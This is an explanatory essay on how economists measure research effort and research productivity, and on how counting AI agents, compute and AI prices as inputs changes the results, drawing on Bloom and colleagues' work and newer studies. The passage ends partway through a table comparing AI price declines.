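# Measuring research effort when AI does research work

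## What is research productivity, and why does it depend on how effort is counted?

Research productivity is the flow of new ideas divided by the research effort that produced them. Economists use this ratio to ask whether a given amount of research still yields as much progress as it once did. Research effort is the total quantity of inputs used to produce ideas, and for a long time economists could approximate it by counting researchers. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have made effort harder to count. Suppose a laboratory employs the same hundred people as last year but now also runs thousands of agents that write code and launch experiments. Its research effort is unchanged if only people count, but has multiplied if the agents count too. The laboratory produces the same ideas under either count, so its measured productivity is lower when the agents are included.

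Studies of science often use "research productivity" more loosely, to mean papers or citations per scientist. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), the literature offers at least five measures, and they do not rise and fall together. The paper also reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5 percent. Growth economists use a stricter measure, which starts from the ordinary meaning of productivity.

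### From total factor productivity to ideas

Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), divides an index of real output by an index of combined labor and capital inputs. In 2025, the output of American private business outside farming rose 2.6 percent and combined inputs rose 1.7 percent, so productivity grew 0.8 percent after rounding. This growth is calculated as a remainder, not observed directly, so it includes more than technological change. The Bureau's *Technical notes* also list efficiency gains, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and other factors. Total factor productivity is therefore a noisy proxy for ideas, though it is the usual one for a whole economy.

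An idea production function links the flow of ideas to research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin from the form that many growth models share:

growth rate of A = α × S

Here A is total factor productivity, or something narrower such as the number of transistors on a chip. S (for "scientists") is research effort, and α is a number saying how much growth each unit of effort yields. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, 2,000 should produce 4 percent. Dividing both sides by S gives the definition of research productivity:

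research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ S

If the first equation is right and α is constant, this ratio never changes. A fixed number of researchers can then keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever, and a subsidy that permanently adds researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested whether the ratio is constant by measuring its two quantities and dividing one by the other.

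Research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises A by a given percentage, and they grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. In an example from the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries, corn yields rise by the same number of bushels every year, so their growth rate falls from 1.5 percent a year to 1.0 percent as the base gets larger. If research effort is constant, research productivity falls by a third under Bloom and colleagues' definition, while critics who count bushels find no decline.

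### The best-known result

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured idea output as total factor productivity growth in each decade. They measured effort using investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but includes software, books, music and films. They divided this investment by the earnings of male college graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort on this measure rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

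Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is steady growth of 35 percent a year, so idea output, as they define it, was flat from 1971 to 2014. Research effort by chip firms and their equipment makers rose 18-fold over the same years, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. They also found that research productivity fell about 5 percent a year for seed yields, and that it fell in more than 85 percent of a sample of firms.

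The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) keeps the 18-fold figure for chips. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes further results from it. In drug research, effort rose ninefold while research productivity fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down by a factor of five. The United States as a whole has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

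### How an error in effort becomes an error in productivity

Because research productivity is a ratio, its growth is a difference:

growth of research productivity = growth of idea output − growth of measured effort

Idea output is already a growth rate, so its growth means a change of pace. If a technology improved by 2.00 percent last year and 2.08 percent this year, idea output grew by 4 percent. Take that case with two different counts of effort:

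- Effort grows 1 percent a year on the first count: 4 − 1 = 3, so research productivity rises 3 percent.
- Effort grows 9 percent a year on the second count: 4 − 9 = −5, so research productivity falls 5 percent.

Nothing about the technology differs between the two lines. The counts of effort disagree by 8 percentage points, and the verdicts on productivity disagree by the same 8 points in the opposite direction. Any error in the growth of effort passes into research productivity in this way, one for one and with its sign reversed. (The subtraction is exact for continuously compounded rates and close enough for small annual ones.)

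If a statistician misses 30 percent of all research every year, the measured level of research productivity is too high, but its growth rate is correct. The growth rate is wrong if the share missed changes over time. Bloom and colleagues say this kind of error could mislead them, because undercounting research in the early years and catching more of it later would make research productivity appear to fall even if it hadn't. The rows below use their chip figures to illustrate how much the result can depend on whose research is counted, which is the only thing that changes between rows; idea output is the same in each.

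| R&D counted toward Moore's law, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each firm's R&D, weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors | 8-fold |
| All R&D of chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The last row is extreme because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the sample's research spending in 1971. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*, a narrow measure of effort in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one simply because it starts from a lower base. In some fields, there is no defensible way to decide which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has a good historical record as a measure of output. They gave up because they did not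 know how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all made light cheaper.

Part of the decline in research productivity disappears when effort is counted as a share of national output. US spending on research and development has stayed near 2.5 percent of output for several decades, and Conversable Economist lists as a possible objection that this share may be the measure to watch. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, and they attribute the whole fall to rising effort. If effort is counted as a flat share of output, almost none of that fall remains. They count people instead because the models they are testing predict that a constant number of researchers will sustain constant growth, and a constant share of a growing population's output pays for more researchers every year.

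Still, only an enormous measurement error could make the long American record consistent with constant research productivity. Measured growth in research effort would have to exceed true growth by about 5 percentage points a year for seven decades.

### Duplication and the exponent λ

The equation so far assumes that twice the effort yields twice the ideas. It may yield less. Two teams can chase the same result, and a field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people. Economists call the first problem "stepping on toes" and allow for such losses with an exponent, λ (lambda):

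growth rate of A = α × S^λ

Doubling effort raises idea output by 100 percent if λ is 1, by 68 percent if λ is 3/4, and by 41 percent if λ is 1/2. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Bloom and colleagues nonetheless use λ = 1 for their main results, arguing that dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. They add that economists do not agree on a value for λ, and that one author has considered a value above 1, reasoning that researchers benefit from one another's company.

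Growth in research productivity is the growth of idea output minus λ times the growth of effort. For the US figures, a λ of 3/4 reduces the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 19-fold, and a λ of 1/2 reduces it to eight- or ninefold. Bloom and colleagues conclude that λ affects the size of the trend but not its direction. This is right where idea output was flat or falling while effort rose, because research productivity then falls for any positive λ. The conclusion is less safe where idea output is growing. In the example with idea output up 4 percent and effort up 9 percent, research productivity falls if λ is above 4/9 and rises if λ is below it.

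The exponent λ applies to whatever effort series S the analyst supplies, so it can't determine what S should include. Two people who agree that λ is 3/4 will still disagree about a laboratory if one counts only staff and the other counts staff and agents. The exponent makes the gap between their counts a quarter smaller on a log scale, but doesn't remove it. Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about choosing the effort series that makes the equation fit best. They report that often no available series fits significantly better than λ = 0, which assumes that effort has no effect on progress.

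### Five ways to count

Headcount is the number of human researchers, usually in full-time equivalents. Wage-deflated spending is a research budget divided by a skilled wage, read as the number of researchers the money could hire. A count of computing measures the processing used to run AI models that act as researchers (inference compute) and to run the experiments that researchers design (experimental compute). A human-equivalent count converts AI work into human time, using either the hours that agents run or the hours people would have needed for the tasks the agents completed. A cost-share index combines the growth of all the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending.

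When people did nearly all the thinking in research, the choice among these ways of counting effort mattered less. Computers and laboratory equipment were tools that researchers used, so a count of researchers missed some inputs but still included the people doing the thinking. A year of one researcher's time was also a fairly stable unit. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their graduate wage with national output per person, and they found a large decline in research productivity with every selection of chip firms they tried. The choice of count affected how steep the measured decline was, but seldom whether there was one.

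That agreement depended on AI labor being negligible, which is no longer true at some laboratories. OpenAI (2026) reported that before June 2026 the agents in its research organization still ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A headcount gives one unit of effort per human workday at both dates. If an agent-workday (eight hours of running time by one agent, whatever it achieves) counts the same as a human one, effort per human workday rose from less than 2 to 4.1 in under three months. Idea output would have had to more than double over the same period for research productivity not to fall. Few people would accept that an hour of an agent's time equals an hour of a researcher's, but counting only people values the agent's hour at zero, which is also hard to defend.

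Weighting by cost could solve this problem if the costs were public. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply an equation of this kind to AI research itself, where A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls. They define effort as a combination of human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, but they found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. They cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents and similar inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They assumed that total effort triples each year, in line with estimates for staff and chips, guessing that inference was still a small share of spending.

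## Is AI a research input, or does it make human researchers more productive?

AI can be either, depending on what we choose to count as research effort before measuring it. If we count only people's work, everything AI contributes appears as higher research productivity. If we also count AI services, meaning the research work that AI systems do, research productivity covers only what neither people's work nor AI services account for.

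One identity connects the two approaches:

ideas per person = effort per person × ideas per unit of effort

Idea output per researcher can be written as I/L = (S/L) × (I/S), where I is idea output, L is the number of researchers and S is total research effort, including AI services. The equation always holds because S cancels. I/L is research productivity when only people count as research effort, and I/S is research productivity when AI counts too.

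Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers in each of two years. In the first year, it uses no AI and produces 100 ideas. In the second year, it also uses AI services that do the work of another 100 researchers, and it produces 150 ideas.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 1.00 | 1.50 | +50% |
| Effort per person | 1.00 | 2.00 | +100% |
| Ideas per unit of effort | 1.00 | 0.75 | −25% |

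Research productivity rose by half or fell by a quarter. The direction of the second figure depends on how much work the AI did. If its services equaled 50 researchers, ideas per unit of effort would be unchanged, and if they equaled fewer than 50, it would have risen. So it isn't enough to know that AI helped. (Adding AI services to people in this way also assumes that one can replace the other, which is often untrue.)

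### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Economists make the same split for the economy as a whole. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour, and it rises when workers get more machines as well as when they use the same machines better. Total factor productivity counts the machines as an input, so only the second kind of gain raises it. In growth rates:

growth of output per worker = capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker + growth of total factor productivity

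Ideas per person corresponds to labor productivity, and ideas per unit of effort corresponds to total factor productivity. More AI per researcher is analogous to more machines per worker.

Output per person and total factor productivity can grow at quite different rates over the same years. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001), a history of the concept, gives figures for American private business. Growth in output per person fell by nearly two-thirds, from 3.3 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1990. Total factor productivity growth fell by nine-tenths over the same periods, from 2.1 percent a year to 0.2 percent. Workers in the later period were still producing more each year, but mostly because they had more to work with.

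The formula depends on measuring the inputs properly. Baily (2023) recounts that when the economist Robert Solow made the calculation in 1957, he found that about 80 percent of the historical growth in labor productivity came from the residual, not from capital per worker. Hulten quotes a description of the residual from the time as "a measure of our ignorance." The residual contains every input the statistician missed, along with any real technical progress, so measuring the inputs better might shrink it.

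### How far can better-measured inputs shrink the residual?

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that measured productivity growth would nearly vanish if measurement errors were corrected. They started with conventional estimates for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, in which output grew 3.49 percent a year and productivity grew 1.60 percent, and then corrected one error at a time.

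| Correction (each added to those above it) | Productivity growth left, percent a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Combine different goods and inputs by their shares of total value | 1.49 |
| Use better price indexes for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41 |
| Allow for how intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 |
| Weight each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent | 0.58 |
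| Weight workers by education, using relative pay | 0.10 |

The corrections raised the share of output growth explained by input growth from 52.4 to 96.7 percent. They hardly changed output growth itself, which went from 3.49 to 3.59 percent, so almost their entire effect was to reclassify productivity growth as input growth.

In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Denison disputed Jorgenson and Griliches's estimate that productivity contributed 0.10 percentage points to growth. His own estimate was 1.37. He considered 1945 an odd starting year because the economy was converting from war production and price controls distorted the output figures. Over 1950 to 1962, the years he had studied, the Jorgenson-Griliches method gave 0.30. He also asked whether the rest of the gap arose only because one side classified as input what the other classified as productivity. Most of it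 did not, and the largest single cause was Jorgenson and Griliches's adjustment for how intensively machines worked, which they had inferred from the use of electric motors in factories and extended to the whole economy. According to BEA's *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021), the two sides moved closer over about five years, and Jorgenson and Griliches ended up assigning a much larger part of growth to productivity than they had at first.

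A disagreement about AI in research can have the same two parts. Analysts may differ over whether research effort should include AI, which they can settle by saying which question they are asking. They may also agree to include it but differ over how much of it there is, which only data can settle. Most of the 1960s dispute was of this second kind, even though both sides accepted capital as an input and had decades of statistics on it. No comparable statistics exist yet for AI services.

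Jorgenson and Griliches also showed that productivity growth is zero by construction if statisticians treat any rise in what an input contributes as a rise in its quantity. Denison had suggested that advances in knowledge would disappear from the accounts under such a method, and they replied that theirs did not work that way. An analyst could easily make this mistake with AI. Suppose a laboratory's output rises from 100 ideas to 150, and the analyst concludes that its AI must be worth 50 researchers. Effort and output have then both risen by half, and research productivity is constant only because the analyst calculated effort from output. A count of AI services must be based on something other than the results it will later help to explain. The same caution applies when an analyst converts reported speed-ups into extra researchers.

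### Two questions with different answers

The models that Bloom and colleagues tested predict that a constant population can sustain economic growth. Ideas per person is the figure to use when asking whether this is true. A constant population could sustain growth even while problems get harder, if each researcher has enough additional AI to use every year.

Ideas per unit of effort measures whether ideas are getting harder to find. For this purpose, work by people and by machines counts equally. If a discovery that once took a hundred units of work now takes two hundred, it has become harder to make, even if AI agents do the additional hundred.

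Ideas can get harder to find while a constant population sustains constant growth. Suppose ideas per unit of effort fall 5 percent a year, about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States, and AI raises effort per person 5 percent a year. Ideas per person then stay constant, so growth does too if the population is constant.

Bloom and colleagues describe a version of this case without AI. In some growth models, research uses goods such as laboratory equipment as well as people's time. A constant population can sustain constant growth in these models, but research spending rises with the economy, so growth per unit of goods spent falls every year. They call this falling ratio economically useless, which it is for their purpose of testing a claim about population. But it would interest a funder who wants to know how much the next advance will cost in equipment.

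### The case for counting only people

The best argument for leaving AI out of measures of research effort is that analysts rarely counted earlier tools, such as mainframes, statistical software and search engines, as a separate kind of effort. Headcounts excluded them. Measures based on spending included what laboratories paid for computers, but a machine that cost the same as its predecessor and ran a hundred times faster added no more to measured effort. The improvement was counted as higher research productivity. Bloom and colleagues treat outside help to chip research the same way, so an idea that chip designers pick up from another branch of materials science appears in their figures as higher research productivity.

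If analysts ignore computers in the data up to 2020 and count AI afterwards, measured effort will jump and measured research productivity will drop when the rule changes. Bloom and colleagues warned about this changing undercount, and counting only people avoids it.

The other way to avoid it is to count the old tools too, and Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, have tried this for AI research. They treat research output as the product of two inputs, the number of people in relevant occupations and the stock of computing power:

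Y = A × K^0.20 × L^0.80

Y is output, K is computing, L is people, and A is productivity. The exponents, 0.80 for people and 0.20 for computing, are based on the share of income that American research organizations pay to their employees, about 80 percent, rather than on fitting the equation to the output data. Over the long run, computing doubled roughly every two years, or about 35 percent a year, while papers and patents doubled every ten years, or about 7 percent a year. Since 0.20 × 35 is 7, the growth of computing alone accounts for all the growth in papers and patents. Measuring research effort by headcount would have counted computing's contribution as research productivity.

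The result repeats, on a small scale, what Jorgenson and Griliches found, and it depends on similarly strong assumptions. Douglas and Verstyuk have no series for the computing that AI researchers used, so they take computing in the whole American economy and assume that a constant fraction went to AI. They doubt this assumption for recent years, noting that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Their performance measures for AI systems also doubled about every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. But the exercise shows that research tools can be counted for past years, at least roughly.

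Another argument for counting only people is that they are the only input research doesn't produce, whereas AI is itself a product of research. Many idea production functions include the existing stock of ideas because past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and a model that writes experimental code could be another example of this. If so, counting the model as research effort would mistake a benefit of past research for present effort.

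However, a product can normally also be an input. Factories make machine tools, and the national accounts record a machine tool as output in the year one factory makes it and as an input in the years another factory uses it. Jorgenson and Griliches thought knowledge should be treated the same way, because people accumulate it at a cost, as they do any other capital. They borrowed a test from the economist Moses Abramovitz, whose "touchstone" for an input was cost, meaning the use of scarce resources that had other uses.

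AI is partly a research input. An hour on a chip that a company could have rented to customers is a scarce resource, so it counts as an input. But the trained model running on the chip costs almost nothing to copy, and when a better model gets more work out of the same chip-hour, the extra work looks much more like the "costless" advance that Abramovitz wanted to assign to productivity. Measuring AI services in units of constant quality still counts that extra work as effort, just as Jorgenson and Griliches counted better machines at the same price as more capital. When a laboratory improves its own models, this method therefore counts the improvement twice, as idea output when its researchers make the discovery and as effort when they use it.

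### The case for counting AI

Suppose a laboratory replaces 50 of its 100 researchers with AI agents that do the same work, and its output of ideas stays the same. Ideas per human researcher double, but the research has not become easier, and the laboratory may not have saved money. Ideas per employee would also double if the laboratory replaced the 50 researchers with 50 contractors, but nobody would accept that as evidence that research productivity had doubled.

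The problem gets worse as automation advances. With ten people left, ideas per person are ten times the original figure, and with one person left they are a hundred times. By then the ratio mostly reflects how few people remain. It would be just as high if the laboratory ran a thousand agents where fifty would do. Ideas per unit of effort would reveal that waste, if the analyst could count the effort.

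An analyst can compute ideas per person from a staff list and some measure of output. Computing ideas per unit of effort also requires a quantity of AI services, and Cunningham and colleagues could not even find the share of research spending that goes to running models. The people-only figure is therefore likely to remain more common for some time, for practical reasons as much as theoretical ones. It is a legitimate figure as long as readers understand that a rise in it may reflect only more AI per person, and so is not evidence that ideas have become easier to find.

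### What a headcount of researchers includes

Counting human researchers is also difficult. Statisticians usually convert staff into full-time equivalents, so that two people who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher. This accounts for part-time work, but not for long hours or differences in ability. Jorgenson and Griliches measured labor as the number of people, times hours per person, times an index of quality that weighted workers by the relative pay of their education group. Under the 1963 weights, an hour worked by a man with five or more years of college counted over four times as much as an hour worked by a man who had left school by the fourth grade. Correcting for labor quality reduced measured productivity growth by almost half a percentage point a year, which was most of the growth that remained after the earlier corrections.

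A headcount of researchers has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it counts a new graduate and a laboratory's best scientist equally. Douglas and Verstyuk accept this and assume that average quality stays constant. Their evidence is that pay in the occupations they study has kept a constant premium over average pay since 1970. The assumption is reasonable while the mix of staff is stable. If AI takes over junior work first and laboratories hire fewer juniors, the remaining staff will be more senior on average, and a plain headcount will understate how much human effort is left.

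Counting researchers also requires deciding who is one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. The eleventh is the number of researchers at leading AI companies, broken down by team and seniority. It would exclude legal, marketing and operations staff and people who build products on top of existing models. The boundary between research and product work will not always be clear. An engineer who used to build product features but now directs agents that run experiments is in effect a researcher, though their title may not have changed.

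Headcount has the advantage that data are already available, because companies keep staff records by role and outsiders can estimate the totals from sites such as LinkedIn. But Chan and colleagues warn that headcount also changes for unrelated reasons, including funding cycles, labor market conditions and shifts in strategy.

### Why headcount can rise while AI takes over the work

Chan and colleagues suggest that a falling headcount would be a sign of automation. But they add that headcount could stay high or even increase until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while some essential part of the work still depends on them.

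Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take a person a week, so one researcher finishes a project every ten weeks. If AI does nine of the tasks quickly and cheaply, leaving the person only the choice of research direction, the same researcher finishes a project every week. Hiring another researcher then adds a whole project per week instead of a tenth of one, so the laboratory has more reason to hire than before, provided it has enough worthwhile projects and enough computing to run them. Once AI can also do the tenth task, another researcher adds nothing, and the laboratory no longer has this reason to hire.

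In this example, AI could do 90 percent of the tasks while headcount grew. A fall in headcount is therefore better evidence about automation than a rise, because a laboratory that is still hiring may have automated very little or almost everything. Whether headcount rises or falls, each researcher completes ten times as many projects, so if productivity is measured as output divided by headcount, the entire tenfold gain counts as research productivity.

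### Have economists stopped hiring assistants?

A fall in research headcount may appear early among research assistants, because they clean data, write code and run first estimates, all of which AI can now do. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) looked for such a fall in economics. It used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, issued from 2018 through October 2026. The models recorded whether each paper's authors thanked a human for research assistance and whether they said they had used AI.

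The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40 percent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 37 percent afterwards. Part of the fall may be a return to normal, since the share was highest in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic may have increased the use of assistants. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is two to two and a half percentage points and only borderline significant (p = 0.08 to 0.04, depending on the series). The evidence is stronger for authors who published in both periods, who now thank assistants three to five percentage points less often. Papers that do thank assistants name as many as before.

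The pattern across fields is not clear evidence that AI reduced credits to assistants. The share of papers crediting an assistant was lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2018 to 2024, by 10.0 percentage points in asset pricing and 7.9 in monetary economics, but few or no authors in those fields said they had used AI. Across all papers, the share whose authors said so rose from zero to about one in twenty. The NBER's small series on statistical methods is an exception. Between 29 and 52 percent of its papers credited an assistant in each year from 2018 to 2025, but in 2026 only 2 of 28 did, while 8 said the authors had used AI. Wallsten cautions that he noticed this series only after inspecting every program. The series' authors also thanked an assistant in 39 percent of their other 2026 papers, so they had not given up on assistants in general.

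Acknowledgments are a weak proxy for employment. Wallsten could not observe the assistants themselves, and whom a paper thanks depends on custom as well as on whom the authors hired. An acknowledgment also doesn't show how long someone worked, so a week's work and a year's work may get the same line. Papers also appear well after the research is done. Tools that could carry out a multi-step empirical task with little supervision arrived only in 2025, so many of the papers in the sample probably began before then. Wallsten concludes that the record so far is evidence against fast replacement of assistants but can't rule out a slow reorganization of how economists work.

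A count of authors would record the effort behind his own paper as one person's and miss the work done by AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, carried out the study under his direction, from retrieving the papers and coding the acknowledgments to drafting the text, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. The study required reading 11,718 acknowledgments, the sort of job that economists used to give to assistants.

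## Why is research spending divided by wages, and when does that go wrong?

Unlike a headcount, research spending includes equipment, materials and AI as well as people's time. Companies also often publish it when they don't publish the size of their research staff. But if a budget doubles and every price doubles too, the laboratory can do only as much work as before. An analyst therefore needs a deflator, a price index that converts spending into a quantity of research. Bloom and colleagues use a wage, so a budget of $50 million divided by a salary of $100,000 gives 500 "effective researchers".

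Wages are the obvious deflator for research that uses only people's time, but most laboratories also buy machines, whose prices don't necessarily follow wages. Bloom and colleagues use growth theory to justify dividing research spending by wages.

### From goods to people

In the simplest growth models, people are the only input into research. "Lab equipment" models assume instead that research uses up goods. The economy makes a single good, which people can consume, install as machinery or put into research:

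increase in A = α × R

A is productivity, R is the quantity of goods that goes into research, and α is the number of ideas that one unit of goods yields. Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into a growth rate. Multiplying and dividing the right side by the wage, w, then gives:

growth rate of A = (α × w / A) × (R / w)

The two w's cancel, so the equation contains nothing new. It writes growth as the product of R/w, the number of workers that the research spending could hire, and αw/A, which Bloom and colleagues define as research productivity. This definition is useful only if αw/A stays constant when α is constant, meaning that goods yield ideas as readily as ever.

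To show that it does, they assume that output, Y, depends on machinery (K), labor (L) and A in a standard way:

Y = K^θ × (A × L)^(1−θ)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of machinery. Rearranging gives output per worker:

Y / L = A × (K / Y)^(θ/(1−θ))

On a balanced growth path, the economy grows steadily and ratios such as K/Y do not change, so output per worker grows as fast as A. If workers receive a constant share of output, the wage also grows at that rate. Then w/A is constant, and so is αw/A if α is constant. This holds even if employers pay workers less than they add to output, as long as the wage stays a constant fraction of what they add.

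The number of effective researchers is also constant under these conditions, as long as the population is:

R / w = L × research's share of output ÷ labor's share of output

A fixed population that devotes a fixed share of its output to research therefore produces steady growth, as a fixed number of researchers does in the simpler models. A falling trend in αw/A is evidence against both kinds of model. In practice, analysts measure research spending R and wages w in current dollars, and inflation cancels out of R/w because it raises both.

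In an example from the OECD, a scientist's inflation-adjusted salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, while an industry's research budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing the budget by the salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the budget goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. The other half buys $10 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000, so each scientist has four times as much to work with, but measured effort has not changed. This is deliberate, because in the model a richer economy equips its researchers better, and the better equipment lets a constant number of them keep A growing at a constant rate.

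The derivation also has to hold for economies that make many products. Bloom and colleagues find that it does in Peter Howitt's model, where the number of products grows in step with the population. In one version of Pietro Peretto's model, a growing variety of products raises wages further, so αw/A rises even though a fixed population can sustain growth. A measured decline in αw/A would be even harder to reconcile with that model than with the others.

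### Which wage?

Dividing research spending by a wage expresses it as a number of researchers, so that laboratories, industries and countries can be compared. It also weights researchers by their pay, which is how Bloom and colleagues allow for less able researchers. If the wage is $100,000, a scientist who earns $200,000 counts as two researchers and a trainee who earns $50,000 counts as half of one.

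The weighting is only as accurate as the link between pay and ability. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, doubts that pay tracks ability in universities, where someone coasting may earn as much as someone inventing a better battery, but expects competition to make the link closer at chip firms. Pay can also change when ability doesn't. If a laboratory doubles salaries to keep rivals from hiring its staff, its measured effort nearly doubles even though the same people are doing the same work.

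Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of American male graduates, taken from a household survey, rather than by researchers' pay. The series doesn't reach the 1930s, so they extend it backward using GDP per person. Nintil questions whether American incomes are a suitable deflator for spending by firms in Taiwan and Europe.

Bloom and colleagues also worry that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. The wage series would then understate the growth in pay for a graduate of constant ability, making research effort appear to grow too fast and research productivity appear to fall too fast. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated their calculations with two other deflators to see how much this matters.

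| Deflator | US economy, 1930–2015 | Moore's law, 1971–2014 | New drugs, 1970–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male graduates' income | −5.1 | −6.8 | −3.5 |
| The same, growing 1 point a year faster | −4.1 | −5.8 | −2.5 |
| GDP per person | −4.4 | −5.6 | −2.4 |

*Change in research productivity, percent a year*

Each extra percentage point of annual growth in the deflator takes a point off the measured annual decline in research productivity. Over decades this adds up. For chips, switching the deflator from graduates' income to GDP per person reduces the measured fall from 18-fold to about 11-fold. But under either alternative, research productivity still fell in 17 of the 18 series, and the exception was one of two measures for cotton.

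Dividing by consumer prices is a bigger change in principle, because it measures effort in goods and so counts the better equipment that dividing by wages leaves out. The blog Nintil tried it on the spending of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and the firms that make chip-making equipment. This spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil reports that effort rose 8.1-fold when spending is divided by wages and 8.3-fold when it is divided by consumer prices. The second figure contains an error, because it assumes that prices rose about 80 percent, while the same passage gives inflation as 55.5 percent. Using 55.5 percent would make the rise about tenfold. The rise is smaller with wages because graduates' incomes grew faster than inflation.

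Wage-deflated spending has also stayed close to actual headcounts. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report that between 1968 and 2019 the number of American researchers grew 2.1 percent a year and wage-deflated spending grew 2.45 percent. They consider both measures incomplete because neither separately counts research capital, including equipment, which grew 3.4 percent a year. But the omission made little difference to the total. An index of effort with a weight of 20 percent on capital and 80 percent on people, roughly the split that Douglas and Verstyuk used for computing and people, would have grown 2.36 percent a year, within a tenth of a percentage point of wage-deflated spending.

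### When AI gets cheaper

That closeness will not last if laboratories spend much of their money on something whose price is collapsing. To calculate the error, take true effort to be a cost-share index of two inputs, people and AI services. Spending shares can serve as weights because a laboratory that keeps its costs down will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. Call AI's share s, and write g for growth, so that g_people and g_AI are the growth of the two quantities, g_w is the growth of wages and g_p is the growth in the price of AI services of constant quality:

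growth of true effort = (1 − s) × g_people + s × g_AI

Spending on an input grows because the laboratory buys more of it or because its price rises, so total spending grows by:

(1 − s) × (g_people + g_w) + s × (g_AI + g_p)

Subtracting g_w gives the growth of wage-deflated spending, which differs from the growth of true effort by a single term:

growth of true effort − growth of wage-deflated spending = s × (g_w − g_p)

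The error arises because dividing a whole budget by the wage assumes that the price of AI rises in line with wages. There is no error if AI's price does rise that way or if the laboratory buys no AI.

If a laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on AI (s = 0.2) in a year when wages rise by 0.03 log points (about 3 percent) and the price of AI falls by 0.9 log points (59 percent), wage-deflated spending understates that year's growth of effort by 0.2 × (0.03 + 0.9) = 0.186, or about 0.19 log points. Changes are given in log points because these can be added exactly.

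The laboratory might spend $80 million on people and $20 million on AI, then raise both amounts by 3 percent the next year to match the rise in wages. Its wage-deflated spending is unchanged. It employs the same number of people but gets about two and a half times as much AI work. With AI weighted at one-fifth, true effort rises by 20 percent. If the laboratory's output of ideas grows by 10 percent, its research productivity rises 10 percent on the wage-deflated count but falls 9 percent on the index.

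The error also accumulates. After three such years, true effort would have grown by 75 percent more than the wage-deflated figure. The choice of deflator changes the result by about nineteen percentage points a year here, compared with about one in the historical data.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the true annual fall in price is much larger than 59 percent. They used weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and followed the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell about 97 percent a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimate that the effective price fell 94 percent a year, or 16-fold (−2.8 log points).

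The price of raw computing has fallen much more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in the United States in 2025, spending on AI computing grew 142 percent and the amount of computing grew 214 percent, so the price per unit fell by about 0.26 log points. The table shows what each price implies if AI's share of spending is one-fifth and wages rise by 0.03.

| Unit of AI | Change in its price, log points a year | Understated growth of effort, log points a year |
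|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of raw computing | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| The example above | −0.9 | 0.19 |
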